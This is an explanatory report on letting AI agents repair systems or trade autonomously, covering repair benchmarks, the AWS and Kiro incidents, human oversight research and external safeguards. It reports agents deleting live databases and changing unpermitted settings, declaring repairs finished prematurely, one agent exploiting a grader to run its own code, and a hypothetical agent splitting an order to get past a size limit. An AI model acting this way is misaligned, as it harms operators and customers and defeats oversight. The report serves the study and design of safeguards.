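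An agent looks for the cause of a fault by reading error logs, measurements and the list of recent changes, but it may settle on the wrong explanation. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) added harmless, passing disturbances to its test systems, such as a brief network delay. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly they found as the cause, and sometimes dismissed evidence of the real fault because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

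Even a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a suitable repair. If an update gives a checkout program the wrong address, restarting the program would load that address again, while returning to the previous version would fix the problem. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on 302 incidents. The strongest language-model methods identified the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. When they correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, they still chose an invalid repair 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. The test accepted only repairs listed in advance, so it may have rejected an unusual one that would have worked.

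Finally, the agent has to confirm that customers can pay again and that the repair will last. It isn't enough for the alert to stop, because a restart can clear it for a few minutes without removing the fault. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,948 failed repair attempts. In 782 of them, the change was in place when the agent declared the job finished, but it did not survive a restart or a recurrence of the fault's trigger.

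### Which repairs carry the most risk?

The agent's options differ mainly in how much they can damage and how easily someone can undo them. From least to most risky, five typical actions are:

| Action | Typical reason | What can go wrong | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting logs | To find the cause | The agent reads customers' private data, or adds work to a struggling server | Nothing to undo, unless private data leaks |
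| Restarting one process | A program has frozen | Unsaved work disappears, and perhaps the evidence of the cause | Usually easy |
| Reversing a release | A new version causes errors | The old version can't read data that the new one saved | Easy if the data format is the same |
| Changing network settings | Traffic goes to the wrong place | Many services lose contact at once, perhaps including the engineers' own tools | Easy on paper, hard if engineers have lost access |
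| Deleting data | A disk is full or records are corrupted | Customers' records disappear | Impossible without a separate backup |

The risk of a repair depends on its target. Restarting one of 20 identical web servers is almost harmless, but restarting the only database can stop the whole business. An approval rule therefore needs to specify both the action and what it affects. Permission to "perform restarts" is too broad, but a rule could allow the agent to restart any one web server at most twice an hour.

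Requiring approval for risky changes would leave most of an agent's work uninterrupted. In tests by Clark and colleagues, 60% to 72% of the agents' tool calls only read the state of the system, and the agents typically ran 19 to 28 such commands before changing anything. Without the added disturbances, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code took on average about three and five minutes, respectively, to submit a diagnosis. A proposed repair could therefore be ready by the time an on-call engineer logs in.

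### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automation can cause a severe outage without any AI. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, had such an outage late on 19 October 2025. Its conventional automation, which followed programmed rules, deleted the internet address record for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

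Computers find a service through DNS, a directory that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan for which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the latest plan into the directory, so that if one failed, the others could continue.

Each Enactor checked once, before applying a plan, that the plan was newer than the one in use. That night, one Enactor's plan passed this check, but the Enactor then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them and began deleting old ones. At that moment, the delayed Enactor applied its outdated plan to DynamoDB's main address in the region, overwriting the newer plan. The clean-up then deleted the outdated plan because it was so old,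 even though it was now in use.

The deletion removed all the addresses for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the error. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the directory as the source of the problem. They then had to apply temporary fixes, which also restored internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the records at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the outage began.

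Other services took much longer to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had such a large backlog that tasks timed out before finishing, and each failure added to the backlog. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines. Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing healthy equipment from service because new machines' network settings had not yet arrived. Engineers ended the resulting connection errors by switching off the automatic removal. The whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours.

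An AI agent could easily make the kind of mistake that caused the outage, although the outage is not evidence about an agent's judgement. The agent might spend ten minutes reading logs and then act on what it learned at the start, even though an engineer or another program has since changed the system. Ordinary code can reduce this risk by checking the system again immediately before the change and refusing to delete anything in use.

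The outage does not show that people should do this work by hand. According to AWS, services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of directory records that need frequent updates as machines fail or new ones become available. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, but planned to bring them back after fixing the fault. It also planned to limit how much equipment a health check could remove at once. People were still needed to deal with a situation the automation's designers had not foreseen.

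### The dispute over Kiro

An AI agent was involved in a smaller AWS interruption in December 2025, but Amazon and press reports disagree about its role. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder summarised the claim in the title of its article, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

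Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

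Both explanations of the December interruption can be true. Excessive permissions may have made the deletion possible, and the agent may still have chosen it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the system, but that doesn't show that an experienced engineer would have considered deletion a sensible repair.

A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. If the Financial Times' source is correct, the engineers had presumably allowed it to proceed without asking. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had the same permissions as human operators and that nobody had to review their changes. Whatever its view of the agent's part in the incident, Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

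The company also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. One disputed incident can't show whether they are. To find out, the company would need to compare mistakes per thousand changes for agents and engineers doing similar work.

### Do agents stay within their authority?

A more destructive case occurred in 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software that car-rental businesses rely on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) recounts reports that an agent working on a task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system, deleted the main database from the live system, along with backups of the storage volume. The user had meant the task to cover only the test copy, but the instruction did not enforce that limit.

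Ji and colleagues tested how often agents make this kind of mistake. They created 69 routine software operations tasks, such as restarting a service, reversing a release or deleting old files, and based each on a documented incident, security flaw or tool. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, some naming the exact object to change and others using vague phrases such as "the old one". The agents could act without asking for confirmation.

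Across five combinations of agent and model, in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both. It changed the wrong object mainly because the target was vague. Signs that a mistake would be widespread and irreversible had little effect on whether the agent went ahead.

Only one version in 32 gave the agent fully explicit instructions, so these percentages don't show how an agent behaves when its instructions are clear. But real alerts are often vague too. "Checkout errors are high" doesn't identify which program to change or what the agent must leave alone. If the agent guesses when a target is unclear, the operator needs to specify the permitted targets before the alert arrives.

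More capable models may not solve the problem. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI held back a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Bank of England expects agents to pose a greater risk of exceeding their scope as they take on more complex tasks with little human involvement, and calls for strong access controls and monitoring. In an early version of the test by Fu and colleagues, an agent exploited a flaw to run its own code on the machine that graded it. None of this shows how often an agent would exceed its authority during an ordinary repair, but it is a good reason to enforce permissions outside the model.

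### How well do agents repair systems in tests?

A benchmark that checks only whether the original fault has gone can make an agent look safe. If an agent speeds up a slow website by switching off its fraud checks, the alert clears and the benchmark records a success.

OpenRCA, an established benchmark, avoids this problem because it doesn't test repairs. In its 335 tasks, agents use recorded data to identify the cause of a failure. Other benchmarks let agents change a running test system, but they score the results in very different ways.

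| Benchmark | Size | When a repair counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 48 tasks | Every service is running | See below |
| ITBench | 42 operations scenarios | The alert has cleared | See below |
| SREGym | 90 problems | The fault has gone and the system is healthy | 78.5% repaired |
| Incident-Arena | 20 tasks | The service recovers, the repair lasts and the agent stays within its permissions | 64.3% passed |
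| SRE-Marathon | About 60 faults per run | The service recovers before the fault's scheduled removal | 2.4% repaired |

According to a comparison by Fu and colleagues, the benchmarks AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym either do not check whether a repair damaged something else or do not document such a check. Clark and colleagues report that restarting programs in a loop, without diagnosing the fault, counts as solving 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems because it clears the alert.

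SREGym scores repairs by checking the live system instead of the alert. Clark and colleagues included 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and the best agent repaired 83.3% of them when no disturbances were added. Results were much worse on new types of failure, such as disk errors or several linked faults. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the older problems but only 28.2% of the new types. When a disk occasionally failed to return data, the agents blamed the application and none suggested checking the disk. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest available.

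The agents also repaired between 22% and 62% of failures after a wrong diagnosis, depending on the agent and conditions. Some corrected themselves when the fault persisted, while others applied a familiar remedy without understanding why it worked. A lucky repair still helps customers, but it doesn't prove that the agent would recognise the same fault next time.

Fu and colleagues tested newer models and counted harmful changes as failures. The best single configuration passed 64.3% of attempts. Averaged across all reasoning-length settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. In 448 of the failures, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. Most of these changes affected a different part of the system from the fault, and 51 altered protected settings on a database server.

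The agent was particularly weak at judging when to stop. In 1,638 attempts, it carried out every action in the reference solution, yet 672 of these failed. About half of the failures happened because the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of work remained. In most of the others, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept adjusting settings after it had fixed the fault.

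Letting the models reason longer helped little. The pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest of five reasoning settings to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per attempt more than doubled. The exact ranking of the models is uncertain because the test has only 20 tasks, 13 of which use the same application.

Tian and colleagues created the hardest conditions. Their simulated services had about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and the agent could act every two minutes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The best overall score was 41.3 out of 100, earned mostly by grouping alerts correctly and locating the faults.

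This result probably understates what agents can do in normal operation. The researchers removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, but agents in SREGym took between six and 22 minutes on average, counting failures as 30 minutes. The study also used cheaper models, and few businesses face a new fault every minute. One agent fully handled none of the faults under the heavy load but 16.7% when there were only five, although other conditions also differed.

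Tian and colleagues' comparison with a system that nobody touched is more useful for judging autonomy. In 7 of 19 combinations of method and model, customers received worse service than if the agent had done nothing. Across the combinations, the amount of failed or slow traffic ranged from 23% lower to 50% higher than in the untouched system. One of the seven was a set of fixed rules, so harmful repairs are not unique to language models.

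Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, which compares human database administrators with automated methods on live databases. The administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated method managed 17.9%. This gap may not apply to simpler repairs, such as restarting a web server.

### The case for letting agents act

An agent doesn't have to match an expert to be useful at 3 a.m., when the expert is asleep. Suppose an outage costs a business $1,000 a minute, and the engineer on call would take 30 minutes to end it. An agent repairs 60% of such faults in six minutes. The alert goes to the engineer at the same time, so a harmless failure by the agent causes no extra delay. On average, the agent saves

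0.6 × 24 × $1,000 = $14,400 per outage.

Now suppose every failed attempt makes the outage 20 minutes longer. This costs an average of 0.4 × 20 × $1,000, or $8,000, and the agent still saves $6,400. Letting the agent act is therefore worthwhile even though it is wrong 40% of the time, as long as a wrong action can't do more damage than this.

Deleting data doesn't meet that condition. If a wrong deletion costs $2 million, one such mistake in every 139 outages would cancel the $14,400 average saving. A benchmark with 20 or 90 tasks is too small to show that an agent's rate of destructive mistakes is safely below that level.

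Reversing a faulty release is probably the best repair to let agents make without approval. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which errors in code and configuration caused 39.5% of serious incidents. The previous version of a program has usually worked for days or weeks, so restoring it is less risky than writing a new fix.

Two runs in SRE-Marathon show how much the choice of action matters. In both, a release pointed to a faulty software package, and the correct repair was to return to the previous version. One agent did this three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered within another five minutes. In the other run, Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It then reversed the release, but too late for the repair to take effect before the researchers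 removed the fault.

A business may not need an agent for this, though. A fixed rule can restore the previous version if failed payments rise above 5% within ten minutes of a release. In SRE-Marathon, the rule-based method had the highest repair rate and scored better overall than all but one of the language-model set-ups. Agents are more useful for faults that engineers have not anticipated.

The case for autonomy is stronger when an agent can undo a failed repair. Stratus, the agent with the highest repair rate in SREGym, reverses an unsuccessful change before trying another. Otherwise, the system may end up with both the original fault and changes left over from several failed repairs. An undo function can't restore deleted data without a copy, so it supports autonomy much more for restarts and releases than for deletions.

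An operator can also make the agent's autonomy depend on whether an engineer is available. During the day, an engineer might approve a restart within a minute, so the wait would cost the business in the example at most $1,000. At night, the agent could request approval, then restart the process or reverse the release if nobody answered within five minutes. For a network change or a deletion, it would keep trying to reach someone.

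Because these benchmarks use faults that researchers planted, a business can't use them to estimate how many minutes of outage an agent would save. It could find out by randomly assigning suitable night-time incidents either to an agent that acts alone or to one that waits for approval. It would then compare the length of the outages, the number of faults that returned within a week and the number of changes outside the permitted targets. The returning faults matter because an agent that ends an outage ten minutes sooner may not save any time if the same fault returns the next night.

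## Do people with the power to override catch the errors?

People who can override an automated system miss many of its errors, and they sometimes replace a correct decision with a wrong one. They do better when they are more skilled at the task than the system, and probably when they have information it lacks.

Suppose a fraud system wrongly holds a customer's £3,000 transfer to a builder, and an analyst has the authority to release it. To correct the error, the analyst has to notice that the hold looks odd, understand why the system made it, judge this payment better than the system did, and act before the delay causes harm.

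Any of these five conditions can fail. An analyst with hundreds of other alerts may miss the unusual one. Knight Capital's engineers noticed a problem but misunderstood it and removed the code that was working. Many decisions leave a person no time to intervene. Staff in Michigan put their names to fraud findings but had to follow the same decision trees as the software, so they had little authority. Even someone who is free to press a kill switch may hesitate if it would stop an essential service. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of the consortium, an industry forum, asked whether such a switch could block payments across the financial system.

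If each condition holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold, the analyst corrects only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the errors.

An override can also do harm. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *q* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *q* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

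Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's errors and wrongly reverses 3% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 5 errors and creates about 30. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 100 errors and creates 24. Reviewing the easier cases, where the system is wrong 1% of the time, would be worthwhile only if each corrected error would have done at least about six times as much harm as each new one.

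### What automation leaves for people

Automation can make people worse at taking over from it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft with conventional automatic controls. Designers automated the tasks they could specify, so operators lost the easy, everyday work and were left with the rare, difficult cases.

Doing the everyday work also kept operators in practice. Experienced operators who only watch a plant for years gradually lose their skills, yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

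Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An engineer woken by an alert at 2 a.m. has no such preparation, and neither does a trader who suddenly has to take over from a program.

Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in asking people to check a computer installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They can't follow its calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

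The paper suggests regular periods of manual control or practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they intervene least often. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment. It also predates language models by decades, but people lose unused skills whether they supervise fixed rules, a statistical model or an agent.

### Accepting work that looks right

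Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for other evidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Looks Fine to Me*, where 36 people supervised a language-model agent that wrote short programs.

Each person completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in another two, and passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements in the last two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, test it or question the agent.

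The supervisors corrected the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure.

The time they took was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. The successful reviewers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures supervision by counting clicks could therefore rate the better reviewers as less active.

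The experiment had no comparison group that checked human-written code, so it can't show how much of the problem came from trust in the agent and how much from the difficulty of finding subtle defects.

Seeing more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could follow the agent's plan, actions and screenshots. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket held only two.

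The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the original display. With only 12 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but its results give no reason to assume that a clearer log makes approval reliable.

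*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the results, so they need to supervise the work as it happens. In the browser studies, however, a full list of steps was too long for people to follow, while a summary of the overall process could hide the step that went wrong. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

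### Too few alarms, and too many

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines quickly. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 studies, which found that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring a written log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

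The coding experiment suggests that attention can fade even faster after an error. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, people corrected it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they corrected it in only 1 of 11. This is only weak evidence that an obvious mistake keeps a supervisor alert for a short time, because the 11 cases came from just six people and the overall correction rate was about the same before a visible failure as after one.

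Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because there are so many and most don't matter. In the earlier fraud example, about 8% of flagged payments were fraudulent. An analyst who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right about 92% of the time but miss all the fraud.

Researchers have little direct evidence of how large this effect is in working teams. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 87 main studies on the alerts that cybersecurity teams receive. Only nine used real alerts from these teams or tested a method in live operation. Most of the others used public test data, which can show whether software sorts alerts correctly but not whether a tired analyst reads them.

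### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trading error at Citigroup in London, described in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), shows how people can miss a problem even when the software displays hundreds of warnings. The programs involved followed fixed rules and contained no language model.

On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's order. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

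The trader then checked a field that normally shows the value. A data feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a.m., a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Reading the full list at one second per line would have taken almost 12 minutes. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British banks and investment firms, 65 of the warnings concerned hard limits. The others concerned soft limits, which a trader could override, and the trader overrode them all at once without reading the whole list. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

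| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard limits | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Both regulators put the amount sold at $1.4 billion, about 24 times what the trader had intended. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

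Two other teams could have stopped the sale sooner. One was covering for colleagues on leave and received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but did not pass them on. Its staff phoned other desks and searched the news for the cause of the fall in prices, although the evidence was in their own monitoring system. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. Filtering is often used to reduce alert fatigue, but here it removed most of the useful alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

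The trader was the first to find the error. At 9:07, they opened a separate risk system, expecting it to show a position of plus $1.075 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and cancelled the sale at 9:10 after several attempts. This check worked because the trader compared the expected figure with one from a system that the failed data feed had not affected.

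The trader could have reconsidered when the soft warnings appeared, but did not. The hard limits cancelled 56% of the basket without anyone having to read a message. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have stopped the entire order.

### When a person has the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to find out how often people improve on an AI system's decisions. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the AI system gave advice and a person made the final decision.

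Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average results divided by the typical variation between individual results.

When people outperformed the AI system, combining the two gave better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (*g* = −0.54).

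In one of the experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. On the reviews, people must have reversed more of the system's correct answers than they corrected errors. If they corrected 5 of its 27 errors per 100 reviews, for example, they must also have reversed 9 of its correct answers.

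Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system. Showing them the system's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a human reviewer always makes decisions more accurate, but weaker evidence about emergency supervision. The experiments mostly measured average performance on ordinary cases, and a reviewer who slightly lowers that average might still prevent one ruinous trade. They were also done before firms widely used language-model agents, and their results varied a lot.

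### What fraud analysts add

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested three professional fraud analysts on their usual kind of work, using past purchases from a large online shop. The shop's statistical model automatically approved 82% of purchases and rejected 3%. The test cases came from the uncertain group in between, of which about 15% were fraudulent. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or send it to a senior colleague. They judged 500 purchases without the model's score and another 500 with it.

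| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per purchase | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 77% | 82% |
| Legitimate purchases wrongly flagged | 19% | 12% |
| Fraudulent purchases caught | 49% | 49% |
| Sent to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Possible revenue lost through errors | 9.5% | 8.9% |

The score reduced false positives but did not help the analysts catch more fraud, and the change in lost revenue was not statistically significant. The researchers counted ten minutes for each case that went to a senior analyst, so having fewer of these cases seems to account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts judged all the purchases without scores first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

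Even with the score, the analysts were right less often than if they had approved every purchase, which would have been correct about 85% of the time. But approving everything would have let all the fraud through. It would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, based on the researchers' cost estimates and assuming that fraudulent and legitimate purchases have the same average value. The analysts lost about 9%, so their review was useful even though they missed half of the fraud. The study did not test whether the model alone could have done better on these cases.

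Adding an explanation of which factors had most affected the score made the analysts slower and more confident but no more accurate. Explanations that listed random factors produced similar results.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), produced quite different results. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that the analysts became faster but much less accurate when they saw the model's score. Half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally saw. A company that tests its reviewers on an unrealistic mix of cases may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about its live system.

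### Sending each case to the better judge

A firm can decide in advance whether the model or a person should handle each case, instead of having a person check the model's answer. Researchers call this learning to defer. For each case, software estimates how likely the model and each available analyst are to be wrong, and what each kind of error would cost. It then assigns the cases to keep the expected cost low without giving any analyst too much work.

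Suppose an analyst has time to review only one of two cases, and an error in either would cost the same. In the first case, the model has a 40% chance of being wrong and the analyst has a 35% chance. In the second, the model has a 20% chance and the analyst has a 5% chance. A simple rule that sends the analyst the case the model is less certain about would lower the expected number of errors by only 0.05, while sending the second case would lower it by 0.15.

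*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) applies this idea to fraud detection with several reviewers, each with a limited workload. Its tests used simulated experts, so they don't show that the method would improve real analysts' decisions. To use it, a bank would need records of each analyst's past decisions and the true outcomes. The late fraud reports and drift described earlier would make estimates based on these records less reliable.

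Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided the work between people and AI in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better on average than either alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### What people know that the data don't

The best reason to keep human reviewers is that they can use information the system doesn't have. After a storm, hundreds of customers might make unusually large payments to a firm that sells generators. An analyst who knows about the storm would understand why, but a fraud model may have no weather data and no similar event in its training records.

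People can also gather new information. In the fraud study, a senior analyst could phone the customer to ask whether they had made the purchase. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that this extra review always reached the right answer, which is probably too optimistic, since a customer deceived by a criminal may insist that nothing is wrong. Still, the call can give the bank evidence that further analysis of the original data could not.

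An unfamiliar emergency is another strong case for human judgement, as the engineers' improvised recovery from the AWS outage showed.

The person reviewing an AI agent's work may be the only one who knows what the right result is. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often changed their idea of a correct answer while watching the agent work. A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes in carrying out the original request, but it couldn't act on a preference its user had not yet formed.

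It is much less clear how often reviewers use these advantages successfully. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud in instant payments, assumes that analysts stop 85% of fraudulent payments from stolen accounts but only 55% of those in which a criminal has deceived the customer, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. These estimates are plausible, but the documentation gives no public source for them. Banks could supply much better ones from their own records.

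### Conditions in which reviewers did better

In the coding experiment, beginners corrected 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. A firm choosing someone to supervise a trading agent should therefore probably put trading skill ahead of experience with agents.

Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their programs had performed. Participants then corrected 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, although practice could explain some of the improvement. Fraud analysts seldom get feedback this quickly.

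Reviewers are also more useful when a firm gives them cases in which errors are common. In the earlier fraud example, an analyst who refuses 3% of legitimate payments would wrongly refuse about 30,000 if they checked all one million payments, but only about 300 if they checked just the 10,890 flagged ones. However, checking only flagged payments would miss the 100 frauds that the model had not flagged.

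These conditions come mostly from laboratory tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on supervising AI relies largely on theory and controlled studies of artificial tasks, and has only begun to examine how people supervise AI at work. A firm therefore needs to measure how well its own reviewers catch errors.

The firm can mix cases with known answers into reviewers' normal work, as in the earlier test of an agent that closes alerts. With 100 known errors, a measured correction rate of 50% would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. The firm should also include known correct decisions, to find out how often reviewers reverse them. Bainbridge warned against making the automated system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Inserting old fraud cases into an analyst's queue avoids this problem, as long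 as the analyst knows the firm does this.

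## Which safeguards work without review of every decision?

Ordinary code can check every action an AI system proposes, at any hour, without the lapses in attention that human reviewers have. But each check covers only one kind of problem, so an operator needs several that fail for different reasons.

| Safeguard | What it measures | When it acts | What it stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
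| Order-size limit | The value or quantity of one order | Before the order leaves | A single huge order | The agent splits the order into small ones |
| Price limit | The gap between the order's price and a reference price | Before the order leaves | Buying far too high or selling far too low | The reference price is out of date |
| Position limit | Current holdings plus open orders | Before the order leaves | Small orders that add up to a large holding | The record of holdings lags |
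| Loss limit | Money lost in a day or in total | After losses begin | Further losses from new trades | The price jumps past the limit |
| Rate limit | Actions per second or minute | When the count reaches the cap | Runaway repetition | A few costly errors stay below the cap |
| Independent data check | Disagreement between two sources | Before the system uses the data | Action on a false price or record | Both sources copy the same original |
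| Narrow permissions | Whether this account may take this kind of action | At each attempt | Actions outside the task | Staff grant broad access for convenience |
| Small trial | Results on a small share of activity | Before full release | A bad version reaching every customer | Rare faults don't appear in the trial |
| Automatic reversal | Whether results worsen after a change | Soon after the change | Lasting damage from a bad change | The action has no undo |
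| Kill switch | Nothing itself; a person or another check triggers it | On command | All further activity | Nobody uses it in time, or it doesn't work |

Several of these limits come from trading but have equivalents elsewhere. A bank can cap the share of payments that its fraud model blocks in any ten-minute period, and an online shop can cap the number of servers an agent restarts in an hour.

Trials and automatic reversal are most useful for new versions of software. A bank might let a new fraud model decide 1% of payments while the old one handles the rest. If the new model blocks payments at three times the old model's rate, ordinary code can immediately send that 1% back to the old model. A trial may still miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a trial of 100 decisions has only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

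### Why the checks belong outside the model

A language model that checks its own order may repeat the mistake that produced it, such as confusing dollars with shares. If a false headline led it to buy, the same headline may also lead it to make an exception to its usual limit. Ordinary code can check the order against a $50,000 limit by multiplying the number of shares by the price. The headline doesn't affect that calculation, which finishes long before a language model could reply.

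Xia and colleagues describe an agent cycle that applies risk constraints at the step where a decision becomes an order. This protects the owner only if the agent can't bypass that step. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the broker's password only to a separate program, or gateway. The agent proposes an order, and the gateway checks it and sends it to the broker. If the agent freezes, the gateway can still cancel its open orders.

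If the gateway itself fails, no new orders should go out. Stopping a purchase is usually safe, but stopping a hedge may not be. The gateway must also be able to block orders, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not do.

### One oversized order

Suppose an agent manages a $2 million fund that holds $80,000 of a company's shares, priced at $50 each. The agent decides to buy another $20,000 worth, or 400 shares, but enters 20,000 as the number of shares. The order is worth $1 million.

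The gateway allows at most $50,000 per order, so it rejects this one. A conventional program might stop there, but a language-model agent may treat the rejection as an obstacle and split the purchase into 20 orders of 1,000 shares, each worth $50,000. All of them pass the size limit. They also pass the price limit, which blocks orders priced more than 2% above an independent price, because the agent is paying the normal price for too many shares.

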